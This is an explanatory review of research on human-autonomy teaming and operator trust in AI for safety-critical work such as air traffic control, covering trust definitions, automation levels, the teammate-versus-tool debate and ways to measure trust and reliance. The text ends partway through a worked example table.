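# Human-autonomy teaming and operator trust in AI systems for safety-critical work

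## What trust, reliance and human-autonomy teaming mean

Human-autonomy teaming is work in which at least one person and one autonomous system have distinct roles and depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Pilots, air traffic controllers, clinicians, drivers and soldiers increasingly work this way, with systems that recommend or make decisions where an error can kill. Most research on the subject comes from human factors, the field that studies how people operate machines. Much of it concerns why operators trust or distrust a machine, and whether the machine deserves their trust.

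Suppose an AI program proposes a landing order and times for eight aircraft approaching one runway, and an air traffic controller must decide whether to accept it. The controller is the operator, the person who uses or supervises the system during the work. Accepting the proposal is reliance, which other people can observe. Trust is the controller's willingness to be vulnerable to the consequences if the sequence is bad, and it is harder to observe. The program's trustworthiness is how good its sequences are in the current weather and traffic, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. A software update can make the program less trustworthy without changing how much the controller trusts it.

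### Automation and autonomy

Automation is a machine carrying out, by rules fixed in advance, a function that a person used to perform. One example is a program that lines up aircraft first come, first served, at a fixed spacing. Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose its own actions toward a goal in situations its designers did not list individually. A program that searches for the sequence with the least total delay, and reworks it when a thunderstorm closes an approach path, has some of that capacity.

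Authors differ on where automation ends and autonomy begins. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, traces the definitions back to 1956 and cites a 1980 complaint that each one depended on the system its author had in mind. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, treat autonomy as a higher level of automation that operates without human intervention. The classic work on trust uses "automation" for everything, and its authors were mostly thinking of autopilots and plant controllers. It remains an open question how far their conclusions apply to AI, and whether any such system should be called a "teammate".

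### Trust as a willingness

Most trust researchers start from a definition written about people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The first party expects the other to do something that matters, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Trust carries no risk until the person acts on it, for instance by handing an important account to a subordinate. In the model, a person acts only if their trust is greater than the risk they perceive in the situation. So a controller may accept the program's sequences on a quiet afternoon but refuse them in a storm, even if their trust in the program hasn't changed.

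Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. People cooperate with colleagues they distrust when a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, because they then have little to lose. Similarly, if an employer makes a controller give a written reason for every refusal, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust him enough to bring it.

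Their definition of trust covers only parties that the truster perceives as acting with volition, which makes it hard to apply to machines. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but, under this definition, does not trust the weather. A landing program is harder to classify because it falls somewhere between a colleague and the weather.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See still applied the concept of trust to machines, arguing that people respond to technology socially and that no operator can fully understand a complex system. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances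 often don't allow it, because an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also matter. Lee and See class the 1995 definition as an intention, which seems a little unfair, since the 1995 paper calls trust an attitude. The two papers agree that one cannot infer trust directly from reliance.

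### What trust rests on

Lee and See group the reasons for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, now and in the past. A controller may have seen the program's sequences work for six months, or seen one fail last Tuesday. Process is how the machine works, including whether its method suits the situation and makes sense to the operator. A controller may trust the program because it allows for the turbulent wake behind heavy jets. Purpose is why the designers built the machine, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. A program designed to save fuel on ordinary days may be a poor guide when a pilot declares an emergency. Engineers now write such limits down as an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to work.

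The scheme mirrors the one for trust in people, where Mayer and colleagues name ability, integrity and benevolence. It is useful because it predicts that trust resting on a single ground tends to be more fragile than trust resting on several. If the controller knows only the program's track record, one bad sequence damages the whole case for trusting it. If the controller also knows how the program works, the same failure may have an explanation, such as a new wind reading that the program had not yet received. The controller can then keep trusting the program in steady winds but not in shifting ones. This is the main argument for transparency, which means showing the operator what the system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen.

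People differ in how much they trust the same automated system. In a 2015 review of 127 experiments on trust in automation, Hoff and Bashir divided this variation into three layers. As Zhang et al. summarise the model, dispositional trust is a person's enduring tendency to trust automation, which is influenced by culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on the setting, including workload and the difficulty of the task. Learned trust comes from experience with automation, especially with the system in use. A trusting disposition does not necessarily make people careless. In one experiment that Lee and See recount, when the machine's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. This result comes from one condition of one study, but it counts against screening operators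 by personality.

### Too much trust and too little

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual trustworthiness. Lee and See describe one failure caused by too much trust and another caused by too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

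Besides the level of trust, Lee and See consider its resolution, which is how finely it separates a good system from a mediocre one, and its specificity, which is whether it attaches to a particular function and moment or to the whole machine. Suppose the landing program is right nine times in ten, and the controller, knowing this, accepts nine proposals in ten but picks them blindly. Of a hundred proposals, the controller then accepts 81 good ones and refuses 1 bad one, which makes 82 correct responses. The controller's trust matches the program's average reliability, but the result is worse than accepting every proposal, which would have given 90 correct responses. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, which requires some way of telling the two cases apart.

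In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) argue for calibrating trust rather than maximising it, as designers long tried to do. In their surveys on facial recognition and biometric payment, they treated the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. They did so on conceptual grounds, as respondents saw the systems only in short videos and had no chance to rely on them too much.

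The standard terms for the behaviour that follows from trust or distrust come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that the operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when one should. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Because abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, the fact that operators keep switching a system off is not in itself evidence that they are at fault.

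Automation bias is the related tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite available evidence against it. It produces errors of commission, such as when the controller accepts a sequence even though the radar display clearly shows two aircraft too close together. It also produces errors of omission, such as when the controller misses a conflict because the program did not flag it.

### Alarms and silence

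Parasuraman and Riley say that disuse commonly comes from false alarms, which often occur because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of real conflicts between aircraft and gives a false warning in only 1% of safe situations. If one situation in a thousand is a real conflict, 100,000 situations will include 100 conflicts and 99,900 safe situations. The alarm will catch 99 of the conflicts and give 999 false warnings, so only about one alarm in eleven will be real. The controller who hears it all day will find it a nuisance, even though an engineer may call it 99% accurate. Designers usually accept the false warnings because missing a conflict is worse, but that tradeoff changes once controllers start ignoring the alarm.

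An operator can respond to such a device in two separate ways, which Meyer's 2004 paper *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* named compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in this narrow sense, is taking no precautions while it is silent. Compliance depends mainly on whether alarms have been true, and reliance on whether silence has been safe, so a controller may ignore the conflict alarm when it sounds and still never scan for conflicts when it doesn't. The idea came out of an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, in which participants judged a stimulus with the help of warnings of differing validity. They only partly learned to discount worthless warnings and were still responding to them at the end. Worthless warnings were hardest to ignore when the display merged them with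 the information participants had to judge.

### Stages and levels of automation

How much an operator has to trust a machine depends on how much of the job it takes over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers can automate four stages of a task separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. They set out ten levels of automation for decisions, which Gawron reproduces. The levels are as follows when applied to the landing sequence.

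| Level | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Sequences the aircraft and acts, ignoring the controller |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the controller only if it selects to |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the controller only on request |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the controller |
| 6 | Acts unless the controller vetoes within a set time |
| 5 | Proposes one sequence and carries it out on approval |
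| 4 | Proposes one sequence |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 1 | Offers no help |

The program works at level 5 if it carries out a sequence once the controller accepts it, and drops the sequence after twenty seconds without a response. If the sequence instead took effect when the time ran out, the program would work at level 6, and a controller busy with a radio call would rely on it without having made a decision.

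The scale describes a design well but is less good at predicting how people will use it. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a fellow critic of such models, agree that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained, artificial tasks to real operating environments. Aviation regulators have since drawn up their own levels for AI.

### What automation leaves to the operator

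In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the operator matters more, not less, as the level of automation rises. Designers automate what they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody planned as a job, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Operators need skill to take over from automation, and that skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, in few actions. One who has spent years only monitoring may overshoot and make the process oscillate, and then can't tell whether the fault or his own actions are causing it. He also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one, but someone who must step in within seconds doesn't have that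 time. These problems arise at the worst time, since automation tends to hand over control when something unusual has gone wrong. This leads to the last of Bainbridge's ironies, that the most reliable systems, which need a person least often, may need the most spending on training.

Later studies of pilots support part of this. Among those Gawron reviews, one used instructors' ratings of 110 professional pilots in simulated flight and found weaker manual flying among those who used automation. Another tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their instrument scanning and hand control had held up, but cognitive skills such as navigating without the flight computer had declined. The evidence looks stronger for a loss of judgement and overview than for a loss of manual skill.

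Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when it fails. Her deepest objection is that if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and on more factors than a person can, the operator cannot check in real time that its decisions are correct. She called this "an impossible task". Even where checking is possible, it adds work. She reports a study in which computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well.

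The objection is strongest where checking a decision takes as much work as making it, but checking is sometimes easier. A verifiable decision is one whose correctness or safety a person or a program can check with less effort than it took to reach it. For example, eight aircraft can land in 40,320 different orders, too many for a controller to compare in twenty seconds, but any one order has only seven gaps between neighbouring aircraft, which a controller can check. The controller can therefore verify that a landing sequence is safely spaced, but not that it is the best order available, and must either trust the program on that point or do without it.

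### Kinds of evidence

Conceptual work like Bainbridge's can show that a job makes contradictory demands on a person, but not how often operators fail at it. Questionnaires and behavioural measures can quantify trust and reliance if they are valid. Researchers can use these measurements to test mathematical models that predict how trust changes after each success or failure.

Experiments are the best way to find causes, because the researcher decides who gets which system and knows when the machine is wrong. However, their participants rarely face real danger and often are not professionals. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teaming found most of them confined to the laboratory. Field studies observe real operators with real stakes, but researchers have less control, because a hospital that adopts an AI tool usually changes other things in the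 same year. Accident reports reconstruct single failures in great detail, but they cannot show how often a habit leads to an accident, since nobody investigates the flights on which it did no harm. Surveys and interviews record the reasons operators give for refusing a system, which may not be the actual causes.

Formal verification provides another kind of evidence, a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a written specification for every input in a stated range. It is relevant only to trustworthiness, since a proof that the landing program never proposes an unsafe gap would hold even if no controller believed it. To certify a system, a regulator has to decide how much of all this evidence is enough to let it into service, usually before any field evidence exists.

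## Whether an AI system can be a teammate or be trusted

Researchers disagree about the word "team" in human-autonomy teaming. Some say a program that reorders landings as the weather changes can be part of an air traffic controller's team. Others say it is a tool, and that calling it anything else is dangerous. Researchers also disagree about whether an AI system can be trusted, because Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust covers only parties that seem to act with volition. Both disputes are mostly conceptual, but they rest partly on claims about how people behave, which experiments can test.

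### The teammate view

Thomas O'Neill, an organisational psychologist, and his colleagues reviewed the experimental literature on human-autonomy teams in 2022, when researchers were using the term so loosely that it covered ordinary automation. The review counted a study only if two or more members worked interdependently toward a common goal and at least one was an autonomous agent with its own role and some degree of agency. In a talk on the review, *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, O'Neill adds that people must recognise the agent as a team member. A landing program that replans around a storm while the controller handles an emergency could meet these criteria if each depends on what the other does next.

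A committee of eleven researchers took a similar view in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a report for the US Air Force. The committee held that an AI system can belong to a team if it takes on a role and responsibilities and can work interdependently with the other members. A soldier's gun, helmet and map do not qualify, however much the soldier relies on them. One committee member, Nathan McNeese, also worked on O'Neill's review, so the two sources are not independent.

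In a chapter on *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, the committee defends treating a person and an AI system as a team. Doing so lets designers draw on decades of research into how crews back each other up and adapt to changing demands. The need for coordination also grows as machines become more capable. The committee concedes that the AI of 2021 fell well short of being a good teammate, but sees value in describing what a good one would have to do. It also doubts that such teams would outperform a person or a machine working alone unless people could predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions based on its input and control it in time.

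Coactive design, a method Matthew Johnson and colleagues published in 2014, gives engineers requirements they can build to. It asks that each member of a team be observable, predictable and directable. The landing program is observable if the controller can see which aircraft it is about to move and why. It is predictable if the controller can count on it not to reorder aircraft in the last few miles before the runway. It is directable if the controller can tell it to bring an air ambulance in first and the program then plans the other landings around that. These requirements are sensible, but they don't distinguish teammates from tools. A good car meets all three, because the driver can see its speed, knows how it will respond to the wheel, and can steer it.

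### How such teams have performed

O'Neill's review found that teams with an autonomous agent tended to perform worse than all-human teams. Results were better when the agent had more autonomy and when the members depended more on each other. Training the team together consistently helped. Agents were not more useful on difficult tasks.

An experiment described in the National Academies report suggests a reason. Teams of three controlled a remotely piloted aircraft, and in some teams a program filled one of the roles. The program could communicate in restricted natural language, but it did not anticipate what its human teammates needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed the processing of targets. The human members also adapted to the program's behavior, and coordination eventually broke down across the whole team. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review covering similar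 aviation studies, reports that teams with a synthetic member scored significantly lower on coordinated awareness of unexpected events.

This evidence has limits. O'Neill says that the laboratory teams were improvised groups of students with little at stake. The studies did not always establish whether participants saw the agent as a team member, although the definition partly depends on it. The agents were also far more limited than current AI, so the measured size of the gap is probably out of date. Even a real gap wouldn't show that the agent is a bad addition, because when no second controller is available, the relevant comparison is between one controller with the agent and one without it.

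### Objections to the word

Critics doubt that a machine can share goals as teammates do. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) sets a demanding standard, in which both partners commit to a common goal, support each other's roles and put aside personal goals that get in the way. The landing program minimises delay because its designers built it to, and it has no personal goals to put aside. Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that robots also lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates.

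The National Academies committee replies that armed forces have long worked with animals, and that what counts is what a member does, needs to know and contributes. After a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, the response combined people, search dogs and drones, and the dogs did not have to search as a person would. This is a good answer to the claim that every teammate must be human, but since a dog at least wants something, it is a weaker answer to the claim that teammates must care about the outcome.

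Another difficulty with calling an AI system a teammate is that it cannot be held responsible. If two aircraft come too close, an inquiry can hold the controller or the supplier to account, but not the program. The committee agrees that people carry the legal and moral responsibility, and says that being on a team does not imply equal responsibility or authority. This seems right, since human teams also have ranks, but it does not resolve the difficulty, because even the most junior human member is accountable for something and the program is not.

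The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects mainly to the effects of calling an AI system a teammate. The National Academies committee reports that he asks whether designers can deliver a perfect teammate or whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertools", "tele-bots" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves a person's goals and the person stays in control. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan warns in SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* that people who treat human-like robots as peers may misuse them out of emotional attachment, expect them to take responsibility, and misjudge what they are for.

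One experiment tested something close to Shneiderman's prediction about how people will behave. Researchers gave 1,261 managers identical documents containing planted errors and attributed the work to an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. Some managers worked in organisations that already put AI agents on the organisational chart. According to MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, these managers monitored the work 16% less closely when it came from a named AI team member than from an unnamed tool. They also shifted accountability from themselves to the AI. In one manager's organisation, when something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake.

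The label had little effect on the other managers, so it may matter only where an organisation has already built it into its structure. The managers checked most carefully when they believed a person had done the work, so people do not necessarily become less careful around something they regard as a colleague. The stakes are also much lower with office documents than with aircraft, and a controller might respond differently.

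The word "tool" can also mislead. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a study of AI agents in the workplace, points out that a person starts a traditional tool, sets its limits and is responsible for what it does, whereas an agent may act without a prompt. Calling the agent a tool suggests that the organisation has nothing to rethink, while calling it a teammate suggests that it is an equal partner.

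### Separating three questions

Ten researchers proposed at the BritCHI conference in November 2026 that the choice between tool and teammate confuses three questions. RC Trust, a German research centre where two of them work, summarises the proposal in *Tool or Team-Mate?*. The functional question is what the system does and how independently it works. The normative question is what role it should have, including who remains accountable and how much control people keep. The experiential question is how people perceive and treat it.

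Whether an AI system counts as a teammate can depend on whether the question is about its function, people's experience of it, or responsibility. A landing program may do work that once needed a second controller, while the law holds the first controller responsible for all of it. Clinicians in one hospital described a sepsis-warning system as a partner, which is evidence of how they experienced it but not of who should be responsible for a missed case. Separating these questions also exposes a problem in O'Neill's definition, which mixes function with experience by requiring both interdependence and recognition as a team member.

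Even when the questions are kept apart, they affect each other in practice. An organisation can state in writing that the manager is accountable for Kevin's work, but this control weakens if the manager then checks the work less.

### Humans as handlers

The committee suggested that teams of people and animals may be a better model for AI than teams of people. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) develops this idea for military systems whose workings their users cannot follow. Wood assumes that such systems will never be wholly predictable, and argues that explanations of their outputs help only if the soldier already trusts the explanations. But people trust other people, and dogs, because they know them well, even when they cannot see how they reach decisions. Wood concludes that soldiers should see themselves as the system's handlers, as they would with a combat assault dog, and not as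 its users.

A handler works with an animal that is trained and usually reliable but may still disobey. The handler's skill is sensing when the animal is likely to misbehave and deciding whether to let it off the leash. Wood argues that an AI's handler is likewise responsible for what the AI does, and must halt a strike that seems too dangerous to civilians, even when an officer has ordered the mission.

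This would be demanding for armed forces, which could not simply buy a finished system and give it to a soldier with a manual. Handlers would have to take part in the system's training, so that they know what data it learned from and what mistakes it made. Wood wants them to try to trick it and break it. After a deployment, they would help technicians trace faults and have a say in any retraining.

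Wood sees several places where the comparison between dogs and AI systems fails. A dog's mistake is usually limited to one dog and one situation, whereas a fault in networked software can spread across many weapons at once. Dogs fail through fear or frenzy, and AI systems through programming errors, bad or poisoned data, or electronic attack, so a handler has to watch for different signs. It is also unclear how a machine could show sincerity, as a dog can. Another risk is that soldiers become attached to their machines and endanger themselves to save them. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot, which defeats the purpose of sending one. He suggests pairing the handler with a program and then loading it into replaceable hardware, so that the handler keeps the same partner if the hardware is lost.

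Familiarity may be less useful with software than Wood hopes. A dog changes slowly, but an update can alter an AI system overnight and leave the handler familiar only with the old version. Making handlers responsible also doesn't give them the means to prevent errors. Bainbridge's objection applies if the system acts faster than a person can judge. Wood answers that well-trained gut feelings are quick, but he only sketches the approach and has no trials of it. He also wants handlers to regard the system as a collaborator, whether or not it is one. The experiment with managers gives some reason to worry about that, although people might be more watchful if they think of the machine as a dog rather than an employee.

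### Trust or mere reliance

Philosophers widely hold that trust is reliance plus something more. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) illustrates this with an example from Annette Baier. Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had only relied on him. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) compares accounts of what trust adds to reliance. Baier and Karen Jones hold that people who trust someone count on that person's goodwill. Russell Hardin holds that trust requires believing that the other person's interests include one's own.

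The argument against trusting machines is that to trust is to risk betrayal, betrayal requires a motive, and a landing program has no motives. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) accordingly says that a robot can disappoint people, and classes their attitude to it as reliance rather than trust. In reply, some philosophers derive obligations from a machine's function, so that a machine that fulfils its function would count as trustworthy. *Honesty and Its Limits* expresses doubt that a tool can have the kind of commitments or obligations that trust requires.

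A simpler reply is that "trust" has more than one meaning. Malle and Ullman, whose work Wood draws on, studied how ordinary people use words related to trust and found two broad kinds, performance trust (whether something is reliable and capable) and moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). With machines, people are mostly concerned with performance. Lee and See's definition fits performance trust and does not require the machine to have goodwill. The philosophers' argument therefore does not undermine most research on trust in automation, though it does count against treating the machine as an object of moral trust.

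*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) notes that philosophers often connect trust with not monitoring, while Mayer and colleagues separate the two. A controller who checks every gap in a program's proposed sequence can trust the program in Mayer's sense, but hardly in the philosophers' sense. Checking is part of the job in safety-critical work, so designers shouldn't aim for the philosophers' kind of trust even if they could produce it. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) adds that talking about "trustworthy AI" encourages people to see machines as human-like, and that talking about reliance instead would avoid this.

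### Whether trust is the right target

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object even to calibrated trust as a general goal. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to believe the tool about the distance, but waiting or turning back might have been better.

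Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust requires a correct answer to judge the machine against, settled goals, and a known set of options. Decision theorists call such problems small-world. In large-world problems, people don't know all the options or outcomes and may not be sure what they want. Accepting an AI recommendation is then a form of delegation, one of several ways to handle uncertainty. A study that measures only how often people accept recommendations doesn't show whether they should have delegated or whether they were asking the right question. Benk and Sokol want AI systems to help people choose a strategy and work out what the decision involves.

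One counterargument is that statistical decision theory can define appropriate reliance precisely. Benk and Sokol reply that it can do so only once someone has settled the decision problem. They do not claim that trust is irrelevant, and their criticism applies to some parts of safety-critical work more than others. Whether a landing sequence keeps aircraft far enough apart is a small-world question with a checkable answer. A controller faces something closer to the hiker's problem when deciding whether to hold eight aircraft or divert some of them as a storm builds, with one short of fuel and another carrying a sick passenger. But a controller with twenty seconds to decide has little time to explore goals with a machine, so much of that discussion would have to happen beforehand, in planning and training.

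### Which choices depend on the answer

Several choices don't depend on which side is right. Shneiderman and the National Academies committee both want a person in charge. The committee also considers it misleading to give AI systems human-like features, even though it defends the word "teammate". An organisation has to decide who is responsible for an agent's actions, whether or not it calls the agent a teammate. The supplier of the landing program has to show that the program keeps aircraft apart, whether controllers trust it or merely rely on it.

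Whether the program is a teammate or a tool matters more for training and the division of work. If it is a teammate, controllers should practise with it as a crew, and its designers should make it anticipate their needs and offer information unprompted. If it is a tool, a course on its functions and limits may be enough, and a program that acts unprompted may be a nuisance. The handler model is probably the most expensive, because operators must leave their usual work to take part in development, and suppliers must allow them to do so.

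The distinction between trust and reliance also affects what researchers should ask operators. Asking whether a machine is sincere makes sense only if moral trust can apply to machines, but operators can judge whether a machine is capable and reliable even if moral trust cannot.

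## How trust and reliance are measured

Researchers measure trust and reliance differently because trust is an attitude and reliance is an action. Kohn and colleagues sorted measures of trust into self-report, behaviour and physiology, and *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) applies this scheme to breast cancer diagnosis. In air traffic control, a questionnaire records what a controller thinks of a landing program, a log records how often the controller accepts its proposals, and sensors record gaze, sweat or brain activity while the controller decides. All three measure trust indirectly, since the controller may misreport an attitude, accept a proposal for reasons unrelated to trust, or sweat from heat.

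### Questionnaires

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) introduced what became the most widely used trust questionnaire, which a journal published in 2000. Jian and colleagues grouped words that people associate with trust in machines and drew 12 statements from these groups. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system". Researchers usually reverse the scores on the first five and average all twelve.

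The scale is less well validated than its popularity suggests. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online collection of questionnaires about people and robots, note that the scale's developers tested single words, did not report how they turned the words into statements, and may never have tested the statements. Some items also concern moral trust. A controller who finds it absurd to call a landing program "underhanded" will answer 1. Because that item is reverse-scored, the answer raises the trust score even if the controller thinks the program is mediocre.

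In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the survey skews toward positive ratings. The likely cause is the order of the items, since the standard version puts five negative items before any positive ones. At least 100 reports had used the survey unaltered. A constant upward shift does little harm when researchers compare two groups who filled in the same form, but it undermines claims about the level of trust, such as that controllers trust a program 5 out of 7. Shuffling the items is an easy precaution.

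*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough defence of the scale. In its first study, 270 people read short stories about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app. Average trust in the medical app was 4.66 when it had performed well in the story and 2.66 when it had performed badly. The scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system. One item, "I am familiar with the system", correlated only weakly with the rest, unsurprisingly, since people can be very familiar with a bad system. The participants never used any of the systems, so the study shows that the scale responds to what people hear about a system, but not whether it predicts how they use one.

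Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. McGrath and colleagues instead found two related factors, one for each. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues found the same in a preregistered experiment in which 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The Army Research Laboratory has also reanalysed data from the Jian scale with trust and distrust as separate factors. The split could be an artefact, because people tend to answer negatively worded items differently whatever the subject. But if it is real, averaging all the items into one score loses information. For example, a controller can be both confident in the landing program and wary of it, which is arguably the right attitude to a good but imperfect machine, but the average would make that controller look indifferent.

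### Shorter, longer and repeated ratings

Twelve items are too many to answer in the middle of a task. McGrath and colleagues cut the scale to three, on which respondents rate whether they are confident in the AI, find it reliable and can trust it. None of the three mentions integrity, but a virtual assistant described in a story as secretly favouring companies that paid it still averaged only 2.92 on the short scale, compared with 5.30 for an honest assistant. People seem to rate a machine lower on every item once they dislike something about it, so the short scale can detect a loss of trust but not identify the cause.

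Longer questionnaires can help explain why operators do or don't trust a system. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) reproduces a 19-item questionnaire by Körber, with statements such as "The system state was always clear to me" and "The developers are trustworthy". *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn and colleagues, 2021), a review, lists its subscales as reliability and competence, familiarity, trust, understanding, and the intention of the developers. Several of these correspond to Lee and See's performance, process and purpose, so a low score on one subscale can suggest what to fix. For example, if controllers rate the landing program as reliable but hard to understand, its display needs more work than its algorithm.

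The same review describes a scale by Schaefer that asks people what percentage of the time a robot will meet various criteria. An engineer can compare an estimate that the robot will be right 80% of the time with its actual performance, which isn't possible with a rating of 5 out of 7.

Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, count more than 60 trust surveys, which vary widely in quality. They recommend short surveys during a task and long ones before and after it, and warn that too many questions tire people and spoil the answers. Ratings during a task matter because trust changes with each success and failure, and a score taken at the end may mostly reflect the most recent failure. Some experimenters ask for a rating after every decision, while others have participants report their trust continuously, as one study in a simulated fighter cockpit did. But asking more often also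 makes operators think more about whether the machine deserves trust, which may change how they use it.

### Behaviour

Behavioural measures do not depend on what people are willing or able to report. Raees and Papangelis (2026) define two common ones in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions in which the person's answer matches the machine's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the machine's answer. Agreement is easier to record but overstates reliance, because a competent person and a competent machine often reach the same answer independently.

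Neither fraction shows whether the person was wise to follow the AI. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ten yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right seven times and the person accepts seven recommendations. If the person accepts the seven correct recommendations and rejects the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are correct. If the person accepts all three wrong recommendations and rejects three correct ones, only four decisions are correct.

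For machines that act instead of advising, researchers count takeovers, such as when a driver takes back the wheel. A takeover may show distrust, but the driver may also want to leave at the next exit or enjoy driving. A lack of takeovers is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the driver's trust is well founded or that the driver has stopped watching the road. Some mathematical models estimate trust from such actions, so their estimates are subject to the same ambiguity.

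How often operators check an AI system's output can indicate whether they trust it blindly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could consult an AI's explanation of its advice or the underlying evidence. Those who used the explanations more often reported somewhat higher reliance on the system (a correlation of 0.26), while those who used the evidence reported lower reliance. It is unclear whether people consulted the evidence because they already doubted the system or began to doubt it after seeing the evidence. In real work, checking also depends on available time, so a controller who checks less during the evening rush does not necessarily trust the system more.

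### Physiology

Physiological measures could capture reactions that operators don't notice or won't admit, without interrupting them. But each signal has many causes. An eye tracker may show a controller looking back and forth between the program's proposal and the radar display. This could indicate distrust, but procedures may require the check, or the radar may be hard to read. Skin conductance rises with sweating, so it responds to stress, effort, heat and movement as well as to doubts about a machine. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, also picks up blinks and muscle tension.

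Mental workload is a particularly difficult confound because it affects both the operator's body and their decisions. A busy operator shows signs of strain and may also accept advice they would otherwise question, so a brain signal that changes as reliance rises may reflect workload rather than trust. Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*, used EEG to study workload itself, which is a more realistic target than trust. Razin and Alexander consider measuring trust from physiology still a research problem. They recommend combining surveys with behavioural and physiological measures to see whether people who say they trust a system also act and react as if they do.

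### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to know what the person would have done without the machine. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. They set aside cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, since nobody can tell from these whom the person relied on. The remaining cases yield two ratios:

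- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of all those in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person held firm, out of all those in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong.

In this invented example, two controllers, A and B, and an AI program each judge the same 100 pairs of aircraft. For each pair, they answer yes or no to whether the two aircraft will come too close.

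| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | A ends up right | B ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 11 | 20 |
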